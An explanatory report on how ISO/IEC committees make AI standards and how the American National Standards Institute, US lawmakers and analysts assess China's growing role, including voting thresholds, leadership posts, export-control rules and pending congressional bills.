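# ANSI and US strategy on China in international AI standards

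## What is ANSI, and how do countries gain influence over international AI standards?

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit organisation that coordinates technical standards in the United States. It represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, through its US National Committee, in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, does much of the formal international work on AI standards. China increasingly participates in both organisations. ANSI told the US government in 2021 and 2022 that this did not threaten US influence, but many in Congress and the White House say it does. The disagreement depends partly on what a country can do with a vote, a chair or a secretariat in a standards committee.

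### Why a voluntary document matters

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Commerce Department agency that coordinates federal work on standards. NIST's March 2026 presentation, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, uses ISO's definition of a standard as a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Much of the work on AI standards defines terms, sets norms for how organisations govern their AI, or specifies ways to measure what a system does, and has little in common with the specifications that make a plug fit a socket.

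International standards are voluntary, but governments and buyers can make them hard to ignore. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product must generally start from the relevant international standard, if one exists. Firms that already follow that standard can sell abroad without redesigning their products, and their competitors have to adapt. As ANSI (2025) pointed out in a letter to the government about the planned AI Action Plan, US agencies also write voluntary standards into regulations by reference. Those standards then have the force of law.

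A public or private buyer can get a similar effect by requiring a standard in a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for how an organisation manages its AI, suits this use because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published a companion standard for the auditors.

### What ANSI does

ANSI accredits organisations that write standards, such as SAE International and UL Standards & Engagement, but writes none itself. It approves their documents as American National Standards if the organisations have followed its procedures. Its members include companies, trade associations, professional societies, consumer organisations and government agencies.

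For each ISO or IEC committee the United States joins, a technical advisory group of US experts decides the US position. The group for SC 42 is part of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, an ANSI-accredited standards developer. Member companies, universities and agencies read the international drafts, debate comments and vote, and the result becomes the single US vote. A federal agency takes part on much the same terms as a company. Other countries have equivalent groups, often called mirror committees.

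### How a standard passes through SC 42

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* sets out the procedure. The 2026 edition is the first with one set of rules for both organisations (ISO/IEC, 2026), and it took effect on 5 October (ISO, 2026). One example of a standard developed through this procedure is ISO/IEC 5259-4, which gives guidance on maintaining the quality of data used to train and evaluate machine-learning systems, including data labelling. It was developed under earlier rules but went through the same sequence of stages.

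A project begins with a proposal, which can come from a national member, the committee's secretariat or certain outside organisations in formal liaison with the committee. The proposer nominates a project leader, suggests a working group and must try to supply a first draft, or at least an outline. The committee's participating members then normally have twelve weeks to vote on the proposal. These are the countries that have committed to voting on every formal question and contributing to meetings. Abstentions and "no" votes without a stated reason do not count.

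A proposal to start a project needs approval from two-thirds of the members voting. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the approving members must also offer experts, so no country can launch a project alone. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) put the number of participating members at 49. If all 49 voted, a proposal would need 33 votes in favour.

The work then moves to a working group, which for 5259-4 was Working Group 2, on data. Countries appoint the experts in the group, but the experts act in a personal capacity. The project leader runs the discussion until they agree on a working draft. The whole committee then has at least eight weeks to comment on a committee draft. This is the main stage at which national positions affect the technical content. The chair decides when the members have reached consensus, which means that no important group of interested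 parties keeps opposing the draft on a substantial issue, even if the members are not unanimous.

Every national member of ISO and IEC may vote on the enquiry draft that follows, whether or not it takes part in SC 42. ISO/IEC (2023) released the enquiry draft of 5259-4 in June 2023, and in Britain BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2023) carried the same text under the national committee ART/1. To pass, a draft needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If only SC 42's 49 participating members voted, the second condition would let 13 of them stop a draft, whereas it would take 17 to stop a proposal.

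If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, members usually vote again on a final draft, with the same thresholds. The final draft of 5259-4 is dated March 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), the standard was published that July (ISO/IEC, 2024), and a European edition followed the next May (ISO/IEC, 2025). Under the new rules, ISO or IEC cancels a project that does not reach the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

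### What each post is worth

| Role | How a person or country gets it | What it allows | Who has it in SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Any national member may put forward a project | Choosing the subject, supplying the first text, nominating the project leader | Varies by project |
| Project leader | The committee appoints, taking account of the proposer's nominee | Leading the drafting, and editing the text if there is no separate editor | Varies by project |
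| Working group convenor | The committee appoints for up to three years, with no limit on renewals | Running the expert group and passing its recommendations to the committee | Ireland (two groups), the United States, Japan and China (one each) |
| Chair | The secretariat nominates and the parent committee approves by two-thirds | Judging consensus and deciding whether a draft moves on, but without a vote | Wael William Diab, United States |
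| Secretariat | The parent committee normally allocates it to a national member | Setting agendas, managing projects, compiling comments and proposing what to do with them | ANSI |

The table shows the convenors of the five main working groups in September 2025. Joint groups with other committees have their own convenors. The Chinese convenor, Ning Sun, heads the group on computational approaches, whose projects cover performance measurement, the efficiency of model training and "lightweight" models. This work is closer to engineering than to the governance standards for which SC 42 is best known.

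ANSI wrote in a March 2025 letter that the United States held the chair of SC 42 and that ANSI managed the committee. Both are still true, as ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027 and ANSI as the secretariat. Diab has led the committee since its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. The rules limit a chair to nine years, so SC 42 will need a new one, whom ANSI will nominate. The new rules encourage ANSI to consider candidates from other countries but do not require it to choose one.

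Approval then rests with the participating members of JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology to which SC 42 belongs. As of May 2026, they included China and Russia (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). ANSI also holds JTC 1's secretariat, and its nominee, Laura Lindsay, becomes JTC 1's chair in 2027 (ISO, *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026*, 2026). A secretariat is a more lasting position than a chair. ANSI keeps the SC 42 secretariat unless it gives it up or JTC 1 votes to reallocate it because ANSI has persistently failed to do the job.

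The rules require the holders of these posts to be neutral. Chairs, secretariats, convenors and project leaders must all act "in a purely international capacity", and a chair cannot also serve as a national delegate in the same committee. The committee's leadership still has discretion, because it alone decides whether opposition is serious enough to hold up a draft. It must hear sustained opposition but does not have to satisfy it. However, two participating members can force a meeting if they disagree with the secretariat's plan for advancing a draft, and the losing side can appeal.

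Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, regards secretariats as a key measure of a country's influence, because they help set the agenda and show a willingness to spend resources. It adds that judging how strategic China's positions are would require looking more closely at the particular committees. That caution seems right, because the proposer and project leader start the text that others amend, and so may well have more effect on the wording of any one standard than the chair does.

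### A private system and a state-directed one

The US approach is based on the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. According to ANSI, the Act requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies wherever possible, instead of writing their own, and to take part in those bodies' work. NIST accordingly describes government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many.

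The government can still contribute through NIST, whose staff work on projects in all five of SC 42's main working groups. NIST also supplies the editor for a standard on reporting AI incidents. In a pilot called Zero Drafts, the agency writes preliminary texts with public comment, then submits them to standards bodies through the ordinary process. But the government does not decide which companies take part. Each company judges whether participation is worth an engineer's time, and it may prefer to use that time elsewhere. ANSI noted in its letter that industry consortia, such as MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, do important AI work outside ISO and IEC.

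In China, the state sets the direction for standards through the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which coordinates strategy, approves projects and represents the country in ISO and IEC. Research institutes attached to ministries develop many of the technical standards. The main one for AI is the China Electronics Standardization Institute, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Clingendael counts about 870 Chinese mirror committees that follow ISO and IEC work, and reports that central and regional governments pay companies that lead the development of standards.

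Company engineers may do similar standards work in China and the United States. A 2018 change in Chinese law gave legal status to standards written by industry associations, and private-sector experts now reportedly do much of the drafting even in the official committees. Clingendael interprets this as the state using companies' expertise to improve its own system without giving up control. The two countries differ more in who chooses the priorities and who pays.

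### From China Standards 2035 to the 2021 Outline

"China Standards 2035" began as a research project that SAC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering ran from 2018 to 2020 to study what a long-term national standards strategy should contain. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the strategy itself, the National Standardization Development Outline, in October 2021. Many foreign writers also call the Outline "China Standards 2035", though that is not its title.

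The Outline mentions AI only briefly, listing it with quantum information and biotechnology as fields in which China should carry out standards research. It covers in more detail how Chinese and international standards should develop together, each contributing to the other. It calls for China to be more active in international bodies and to cooperate more closely on standards with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. One of its targets for 2025 was also to convert at least 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones, which would bring Chinese practice closer to what ISO and IEC had already agreed.

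China's effort abroad predates the Outline. By September 2019 it had made 90 agreements on standards cooperation with 52 countries and regions, and had begun translating its domestic standards to help partners adopt them. Clingendael argues that countries that adopt Chinese norms at home become more likely to support them in international committees. It also cites reports from practitioners that China sometimes persuades others to vote with it, although the organisations do not officially allow members to align their votes. The mechanism is plausible, but 33 out of 49 votes is a lot to win, and an agreement on railway or telecoms standards does not necessarily determine how a country votes on AI.

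### Why the ITU is a different case

Accounts of Chinese influence often group ISO and IEC with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but the ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. The State Department leads for the United States there, and ANSI does not represent the country. China's representative is its industry ministry, not SAC.

ISO and IEC are not based on a treaty, and their members are national standards organisations or committees. A member can be private, like ANSI, or part of a government, like SAC. The ITU has a formal link to SC 42 that lets it send experts to working groups and propose new projects, but it has no vote there. A Chinese success in the ITU therefore gives China no additional vote in SC 42. Washington can instruct its own delegation in the ITU, but in SC 42 it has to persuade an advisory group that includes companies as well as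 its agencies.

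## How large is China's role, and does ANSI regard it as a threat?

ANSI (2021) gave its fullest answer in December 2021, when it concluded that China's rise did not threaten US influence. It was responding to NIST's request for public comments to inform a study, ordered by Congress, of how Chinese policies and coordination among Chinese companies affected international standards bodies. Some of NIST's questions were leading, such as whether standards for emerging technologies promoted China's interests "to the exclusion of other participants", and how the United States could "mitigate the influence" of China. ANSI worked with a China task force from its international policy group and replied on behalf of the US standards community.

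ANSI had an interest in that conclusion, because a finding of serious danger would have strengthened the case for closer government control of the system it coordinates. It also knew the committees better than most who disagreed with it, and it supported its view with figures.

### Posts and memberships across ISO

The figures cover all of ISO, where AI is a small part of the work.

| | 2016 | May 2021 | Change |
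|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariats, United States | 110 | 98 | −12 |
| Secretariats, China | 72 | 69, after a peak of 79 | −3 |
| Participating memberships, United States | 581 | 561 | −20 |
| Participating memberships, China | 670 | 711 | +41 |

China and the United States both held fewer secretariats in 2021 than in 2016. The United States lost more but still had 29 more than China. China had 89 more participating memberships than the United States in 2016 and 150 more in 2021. It therefore participated in at least 150 ISO committees in which the United States did not. The United States had no vote on which projects those committees started. That may matter little where American companies use standards from other organisations, but the totals don't show how often that was why the United States did not participate.

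The measured growth in Chinese secretariats depends a good deal on the starting year. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, reported much faster growth over a longer period. A chart in its *China in International Standards Setting* shows a 73 per cent rise between 2011 and 2020, a figure that ANSI also used. The council's own reply to NIST, *Comments on China's Influence in International Standards Setting for Emerging Technologies* (2021), put the rise from 2011 to 2021 at 58 per cent.

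These numbers are fairly consistent. If ANSI's peak of 79 came in 2020, both percentages imply that China had about 45 secretariats in 2011. It would then have gained about 27 by 2016 and had no net gain over the next five years. The match is rough, partly because the council's chart includes "twinned" secretariats, which two countries share. Still, most of the rise in Chinese secretariats seems to have ended well before Congress ordered its study.

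ANSI also examined China's proposals for new fields of work in ISO. These are more ambitious than proposals for single standards because approval can lead to a new committee. About half succeeded, or slightly fewer if two successes that ANSI's table lists twice are each counted once. Other countries clearly felt able to turn China down, but it is harder to judge whether half is a high or low rate without the same figure for Germany, Japan or the United States.

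### A Chinese project in an American-run committee

China proposed ISO/IEC 5259-4, the data quality standard discussed in the previous section, and led the work on it in SC 42, which had an American chair and secretariat. The members approved it by 19 votes to 1. This must have been the vote to start the project, since ANSI reported the result in 2021, two years before the enquiry draft.

With 20 votes cast, a two-thirds majority required 14. China had one vote, so it needed at least 13 others, and it got 18. The United States held the chair and secretariat but could not have used them to stop the project even if it had wanted to. The result shows that almost no country that voted objected to China leading the work, though it does not show that 19 countries cared much about data quality, because abstentions do not count.

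This is partly because of the standard's subject, which ISO/IEC describe as general approaches for organisations of any type or size. A company can follow such a framework with whatever technology it already uses, so it is hard to see what advantage a Chinese supplier would gain.

China chose the subject and led the drafting of what is now an international standard. A critic could instead conclude from this case that if China can do this with a harmless standard, it can try with a more consequential one. Comparing China's first draft with the published text would test this by showing how much survived three years of comments from other countries, which a vote count can't show.

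### Does holding a post give a country influence?

ANSI argued that posts and proposals are not the same as influence. ISO and IEC rules partly support this, since they require post holders to be neutral and leave the main decisions to national votes. Counts of posts also treat them all as equal, although a secretariat in a busy AI committee probably matters more than one in a committee that rarely meets.

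The US-China Business Council disagreed in part, telling NIST that people in leadership posts do influence a committee's agenda and how it uses its time. The council's members want to keep trading with China, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, and its view deserves some weight. A committee that spends two years on one country's topic has less time for another's, even if every vote is fair.

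US officials, and ANSI itself in its 2025 letter on the AI Action Plan, have pointed to American posts as a sign of US leadership. This is inconsistent with the argument that posts are poor evidence of Chinese influence. A more consistent position is that posts give modest influence to whoever holds them. On that view, the United States has the advantage in SC 42, while China has gained some ground in ISO as a whole since 2011.

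ANSI also discussed the subsidies that local governments in China pay for work on international standards. These subsidies can lead companies to propose standards that few buyers want, which increases the number of Chinese proposals without making other countries more likely to support them. But they also pay for engineers' time, which many American companies are reluctant to provide. Over several years, this could produce a group of experienced Chinese project leaders, some with good proposals.

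ANSI also noted that Chinese policy on international standards had moved from a word it translated as "dominate" to one it translated as "take lead". This is weak evidence about intentions, since a government may drop a word simply because it alarms foreigners. The newer word, *qiantou* (牵头), is commonly used in Chinese for the organisation that coordinates a joint task, and it reappears in China's claims about AI standards in 2026.

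### The case that China is a threat

Critics object to how China seeks influence as well as how much it has. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021), alleged that China pays companies to propose standards and coerces Chinese firms into voting as a bloc. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *NIST Development of International Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2022), complained of "state-directed interference". The Chamber was answering the same NIST request as ANSI, so American business did not give a single answer.

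Bloc voting is a serious problem in organisations where companies vote. In SC 42 each country has one vote, so Chinese companies that agree with each other still share a single vote. State pressure could decide how China casts it, but every country has to settle on a single position somehow. The allegation of bloc voting would matter more for SC 42 if China were coordinating the votes of other countries. Clingendael has cited practitioners' reports of this, though not about AI specifically.

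Representative Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, raised the issue with Laurie Locascio, then the director of NIST, at a House science committee hearing on 10 May 2023. He told her that the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, had said the Chinese Communist Party was "co-opting international standards boards", and asked if she agreed. The Coalition for a Prosperous America published her answer in *Rep. Posey Warns of China Taking Lead in ISO Standardization* (2023), and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, printed part of it in nearly the same words.

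Locascio neither accepted nor rejected the NSA's word. She said China had become much more prominent and wanted to set the global "gold standard", but that the United States still held more leadership positions. This is close to ANSI's figures, although she sounded more worried. When Posey asked about the danger of China leading on AI standards, she called the question of who would lead "truly existential" and said autocratic societies should not put their values into global standards.

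She was less worried about China's presence in the committees. As long as China took part in international negotiations, she told Posey, its standards would not become trade barriers. The greater risk was that China might withdraw and rely on its own standards, which would split the world market. The US-China Business Council's earlier report had credited China's participation with bringing Chinese national standards closer to international ones, which makes it cheaper for foreign companies to sell in China. Pushing China out of the committees could therefore harm American exporters.

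Much of the evidence for a Chinese threat comes from telecommunications. At the same hearing, Representative Dale Strong of Alabama asked about Chinese influence in the Third Generation Partnership Project, which writes standards for mobile networks. According to the official transcript, *An Overview of the Budget Proposal* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024), Locascio replied that the election of an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to lead the ITU had been a "very clear win". She added that the ITU works differently from other standards organisations.

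Thirteen Republican members of the House, including Posey and the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, wrote to Locascio that November. Their letter, *NIST Standards Letter* (2023), from Posey's office, referred to concerns that China was attempting to undermine international standards bodies. The members asked how NIST responded when research institutes with ties to the Chinese military succeeded in creating standards. They also asked about bodies that China had "flooded" with participants or submissions, again giving the ITU as an example.

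### What independent analysts found

The study that Congress had ordered appeared in August 2022. NIST contracted Makwa Global, which passed the work to Exovera's Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis (CIRA), a think tank that serves the US government. The members of Congress drew their questions about military institutes from CIRA's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022). But they noted that CIRA had found limits to China's influence. Its example was "New IP", a proposal by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei that other members of the standards bodies rejected. The letter wrongly expands "IP" as intellectual property; Huawei had proposed a new internet protocol in the ITU.

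The letter lists AI among the subjects that CIRA's study did not cover. It also states that NIST had neither edited nor reviewed the study. So the official investigation, which might have settled the argument between ANSI and its critics, contains little about the committee that matters most for AI.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, came closer to ANSI's view in *Standardizing the future* (2021). The study found that Chinese representation in standards bodies was far from disproportionate, and that the United States had at least half the votes in 11 of the 39 bodies examined. Those 11 cannot include ISO or IEC, where no country has more than one vote, but much standards work takes place in organisations where American companies are very strong. The Atlantic Council published the study with the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes American technology companies, so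 it was not wholly independent of the industry, although such a group might have been expected to stress the Chinese threat.

Neither side had a direct measure of influence. Posey asked Locascio whether NIST tracked which Chinese standards other countries were adopting, and she said the government did not. Six months later, the members' letter asked whether the United States tracked its own influence in international standards. Adoption data would be more useful than counts of secretariats because it would show whether Chinese-led standards change what people buy and build.

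### China's claim to have led 78 AI standards

The most recent figure comes from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, the parent body of SAC, which announced on 24 November 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of these are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and security. The other 49 cover the use of AI in particular sectors, including manufacturing and smart cities.

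The figure of 78 is large, but it is not a count of published standards. Xinhua's Chinese report, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (Wang, 2026), describes China as having led (*qiantou*) the standards' *yanzhi* (研制), or research and development, which can cover drafts and projects that have only just begun. The official Wang quoted on the 49 sector standards was vaguer still, speaking of leading the effort to "push forward" their development.

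"Led" could also mean that a country proposed the standard, supplied the project leader or ran the working group. ISO/IEC 5259-4 would presumably count as led by China, which proposed it and supplied the project leader but still needed other countries' votes. Judging the claim would require a list of the 78 projects, with China's role in each and the stage each project had reached.

Some of the 78 standards are probably outside SC 42. Wang's report places the 29 foundational standards in ISO and IEC, but those bodies have other committees for user interfaces and information security. Standards for smart water systems or factories probably belong to specialist committees too. China may be gaining more influence over how particular industries use AI than over the general standards that SC 42 writes. If so, a debate focused on SC 42's chair and secretariat could miss much of the change.

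China is also proposing standards on newer problems. The same administration announced that it had worked with several other countries on guidance about the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. It called this the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. The subject falls within SC 42's field. If the proposal goes there, having partners from the start should help China find the votes and experts it needs.

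### A sharper warning, without a named country

ANSI's language has become more guarded since 2021. Every five years it leads industry, government and other groups in revising the US Standards Strategy, a statement of national policy. For the latest edition, 40 organisations and individuals sent comments between August and September 2025. A member of the review committees linked the revision to competition with China in a post that August, *United States Standards Strategy Update Available for Comment*. ANSI's account of the main themes in the comments, the *U.S. Standards Strategy 2025 Summary of Comments Received*, does not mention China.

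In the October draft, *United States Standards Strategy (Draft)* (2025), ANSI wrote that more governments and companies were taking part in standards work and that this "benefits the international standards system". In the next sentence, it warned of "apparent attempts to exploit standards processes for geopolitical gain". The draft does not name China or any other country as responsible. ANSI kept its 2021 view that wider participation is good in itself, but added a concern about how some participants behave.

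ANSI's board approved the final strategy on 10 December 2025, and ANSI launched it on 6 January 2026. The warning about manipulation is more prominent than in the draft, where the first objective was to strengthen the US commitment to international standards and a line about preventing manipulation came further down. In the executive summary of the final edition, *United States Standards Strategy, 2025* (2025), "defending against geopolitical manipulation" is part of the first objective. ANSI went further in the accompanying *United States Standards Strategy FAQ*, where it accused "some governments" of trying to create standards that favour their own industries, though neither document names China.

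This does not contradict what ANSI told NIST in 2021, since a government can try to manipulate a committee and fail. But in the draft, the summary and the FAQ, ANSI gives no example of a standard that a government has manipulated and does not update its 2021 figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the evidence has changed or only the political climate in Washington.

Locascio is now ANSI's president and chief executive. When ANSI (2026) launched the strategy, she said it would help American companies shape standards for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing while protecting transparency and consensus. She did not repeat her 2023 warning about autocratic societies. ANSI has to work with SAC in ISO, which may be one reason it is cautious about naming China.

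## What does ANSI want from the federal government, and what has Congress proposed?

ANSI wants the federal government to make it cheaper for Americans to take part in international standards work, while leaving them to decide what to work on. Since 2024, members of Congress have proposed several bills, mainly to fund grants for hosting standards meetings in the United States. None has become law, and the sums are small. The first bill included $10 million over four years, and two later bills included $5 million over five years. The bill that advanced in July 2026 didn't specify an amount when introduced.

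### ANSI's four requests

ANSI asked the federal government to provide money to lower the cost of taking part in standards work, widen the tax credit for research and development, give more support to federal agencies' own experts, and keep standards work free of export controls. It made these requests in its December 2021 comments to NIST and again on 17 March 2022, when Mary Saunders, its vice president for government relations, testified before a subcommittee of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

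ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write their standards, so employers have to cover their salaries and travel, often for years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, critiqued the 2024 Senate bill in *Warner-Blackburn Bill to Maintain US Leadership in Technical Standards Is Well-Intentioned*, which cites an estimate that one engineer's international standards work can cost a company up to $300,000 a year. At that rate, an engineer who followed one project for the 36 months that ISO and IEC now allow would cost $900,000. Competitors can use the finished standard whether or not they helped pay for it, which is the usual economic argument for a subsidy.

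ITIF also wants Congress to reduce this cost for companies by extending the existing tax credit for research and experimentation to international standards work. A company could then choose its own committees and claim back part of the expense without applying for a grant. The credit would do little for universities and non-profits, which generally pay no income tax, or for start-ups that have yet to make a profit. The direct funding ANSI wants would help them more.

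The request about agency experts follows from the 1995 law that directs agencies to take part in voluntary standards bodies. An agency can do that only if it gives its staff the time and the travel budget. ITIF describes US officials who could not vote in a standards body because they had missed too many meetings. It also reports that American experts have run for election in the main mobile-network standards body without the US government's knowledge or its vote. An agency expert who attends SC 42 irregularly is also unlikely to have much effect on a draft, though neither example comes from that committee.

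### How the Huawei listing kept American companies out of meetings

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to the foreign organisations on it. US export law can treat telling a foreign company how something works as an export. Published information is exempt, but drafts and technical arguments inside a standards committee are often unpublished. American companies therefore could not be sure whether their engineers needed a licence to answer a question from a Huawei engineer in the same working group.

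Some companies told their engineers to say less or stay away. Huawei could carry on as before, so a measure aimed at Huawei weakened the American side. ITIF adds that standards bodies that included Huawei left or avoided the United States for fear of breaking the rules. It also says that Chinese experts went home and, with their government's help, wrote duplicate standards that put American companies at a disadvantage. This resembles the split in the world market that Locascio warned Congress about in 2023.

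Commerce issued a first remedy in June 2020, allowing companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. But the rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates. The uncertainty remained for AI standards because Commerce had also added several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, to the Entity List in October 2019.

This was the situation when ANSI wrote to NIST and Saunders testified. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which took a much more negative view of China than ANSI did, made the same request in its own comments. In September 2022 Commerce extended the permission to cover every organisation on the Entity List, and some software as well as technology. It revised the rules again in July 2024 to make participation easier. The 2022 rule did not cover the most tightly controlled technology, but few companies would want to put that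 into a public standard. ITIF considered the problem fixed by the time it criticised the 2024 bill. Of ANSI's four requests, the government has most clearly granted this one, and it did so by regulation, without a new law.

### Support without direction

ANSI wanted the government to pay for more participation and supply more experts, but not to choose the private sector's priorities or tell companies what to propose. The American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, FYI, described the March 2022 hearing as a dissent from proposals for more US control over standards-setting. Some committee members and industry leaders argued that such control could reduce American influence, and called for strengthening NIST instead. In *Setting the Standards*, the committee's chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson (2022), said the government's role was to fund research, provide technical input,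 identify gaps and adopt standards where it could.

The Atlantic Council had reached a similar conclusion in 2021. It recommended more public investment in American technology, so that the United States would have better products to offer as the basis for standards. It also warned against copying China's attempts to influence the standards bodies.

One practical reason for this limit is that the United States criticises China for directing its companies, and it would lose that argument if Washington began directing its own. Agencies also know less about most of the technology than the companies that build it, as ITIF points out. However, companies send engineers where they expect a return, which may not be where the country has most at stake. For example, a standard for reporting AI incidents might matter a great deal to the public without increasing any company's software sales. Unconditional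 funding could also pay companies for work they would have done anyway.

Coordination within the government raises fewer objections. In 2020 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a committee of senior officials to coordinate federal policy on international standards. Such a committee could help agencies agree on a position before they join a technical advisory group. It would conflict with ANSI's position only if it also gave instructions to the companies in the group.

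### What the bills would do

Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the first of the bills, S. 3849, on 29 February 2024. Warner's office said in *Warner, Blackburn Introduce Legislation to Reestablish U.S. Leadership in International Standards-Setting* (2024) that Chinese companies backed by the Communist Party had "overtaken the U.S." That claim is much stronger than ANSI's figures support, at least for leadership posts in ISO. But the bill proposed mild measures. NIST would report to Congress on US participation in standards for AI and other emerging technologies, build a web portal to help people find and join committees, and run a pilot programme of grants for hosting meetings.

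The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill on 31 July 2024, according to FYI's page on the *Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act of 2024*. It went no further before that Congress ended, and the two senators introduced a new version as S. 1269 in April 2025. Representatives have since put most of the same provisions into two House bills.

| Bill | What it adds to or changes in the 2024 plan | Money for the grants | Status |
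|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3849, February 2024 | The original report, portal and pilot | $10 million over four years, according to Warner's office | Lapsed after committee approval |
| S. 1269, April 2025 | A briefing in place of the report; the State Department shares in most of the work | $5 million for fiscal years 2024–2028 | In committee |
| H.R. 8516, April 2026 | The same measures as part of a large AI bill, with no State Department role | $5 million for fiscal years 2027–2031 | Referred to committees |
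| H.R. 9326, June 2026 | A duty on NIST to promote standards led by the private sector; no State Department role | None named in the introduced text | Approved by House Science on 21 July 2026 |

S. 1269, the *Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), authorises only $5 million, but the Office of Senator Mark Warner again announced $10 million over four years in *Warner, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Reestablish U.S. Leadership in International Standards Setting* (2025). Much of the announcement repeats the 2024 one word for word, so the office may have kept the old figure. The authorised period was also out of date, since fiscal year 2024 had ended six months before the senators introduced the bill.

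The *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516), a 2026 House bill, moves the period to 2027–2031. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Two of its sections cover standards, and others deal with AI research, deepfakes, whistleblowers and education.

H.R. 9326 grew out of a different House bill, the *Utilize Standards for All Act* (2025), H.R. 4906, which would have required NIST's director to advance openness, due process and consensus in international standards. Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, and Obernolte introduced H.R. 9326, the *Utilize Standards for All Act* (2026), or USA Act, in June 2026. It combines those principles with the briefing, portal and pilot from the Senate bill. It calls voluntary standards from a private sector-led process the "cornerstone" of the American system and directs NIST to support private-sector stakeholders.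 Of all the bills, it is the closest to ANSI's own description of what the government should do.

The long title of H.R. 9326 still mentions the State Department, but the introduced text gives it no specific duties. S. 1269 requires NIST to coordinate with the Secretary of State on the briefing, the portal and the grants. The House approach suits ISO and IEC better, while the State Department's knowledge would be more useful for the ITU, where the department leads the US delegation.

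The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved H.R. 9326 by voice vote after adopting a substitute text and four amendments from Democrats. According to the committee's summary, two amendments from Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon deal with access. One has NIST's briefing also cover the barriers facing small and medium-sized businesses, universities and non-profits. The other has NIST consider, when it awards grants, whether an applicant helps more people take part in meetings. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina added measures to increase participation by US stakeholders and to protect sensitive information.

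The bill then went to the full House, which does not appear to have acted on it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Warner's office quoted support for the 2024 bill from Cisco, IEEE-USA, the App Association and the XR Association, which represents companies in virtual and augmented reality. ANSI is not on that list, so its position on the bill is unclear, though it might have had little to object to because the bill left the private system alone. ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society and a major standards developer, wrote approvingly about H.R. 9326 in *USA Act Highlights Importance of U.S. Leadership in International Standards*.

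### ITIF's objections

ITIF called the 2024 bill well-intentioned and liked several parts of it, including the plan to find out which agencies take part in standards work. NIST had stopped compiling figures on agency participation in 2015 and had never reported which standards bodies agency staff attended. ITIF wanted the bill to require that detail, along with a review of the standards attachés at US embassies, some of whom it thought were in the wrong countries.

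Its main complaint was that Congress would be giving NIST more work without new money. An authorisation only permits spending, and NIST receives nothing until Congress passes a separate appropriation. Without one, NIST has to drop the project or take the money from something else. ITIF even said that bills of this kind make NIST's situation worse.

The $5 million in S. 1269 and H.R. 8516 is only for the meeting pilot, so NIST would have to pay for the briefing and the portal out of its existing budget. H.R. 9326, as introduced, makes the pilot depend on available funds but requires the briefing and the portal either way.

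ITIF also objected that the bill ignored visas. Foreign experts often face long and unpredictable waits for US visas, which leads standards bodies to meet elsewhere. A grant can cover the cost of hosting an ISO committee meeting, but the committee's Chinese and Indian members also need to be able to attend. If they can't, other countries can reasonably question the result, and China has another argument for writing its own standards. Neither S. 1269 nor the introduced version of H.R. 9326 mentions visas.

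Both bills also leave the research tax credit unchanged, likely in part because tax law belongs to other committees, Ways and Means in the House and Finance in the Senate. ITIF had wanted NIST to identify barriers to participation. Bonamici's amendment addresses part of that criticism, though a briefing would only describe the barriers.

### Would grants for meetings meet the costs ANSI describes?

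The proposed grants would cover a small part of the cost of taking part in standards work. Under S. 1269 and both House bills as introduced, a grant goes to a standards organisation or the host of its meeting and pays no more than half the expected cost of the meeting. It can cover planning, the venue and other event costs. The bills do not provide for an American engineer's salary or travel to a meeting in Seoul or Berlin, which make up most of the expense over the life of a project.

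Holding a meeting in the United States saves American participants an international trip, and it might lead a small company or university to send someone for the first time. But international committees rotate their meeting locations, and a newcomer who attends one US meeting but cannot afford the next two abroad will have little influence on the draft. ITIF argues that influence comes from submitting good drafts early, which takes months of an expert's time before the meeting.

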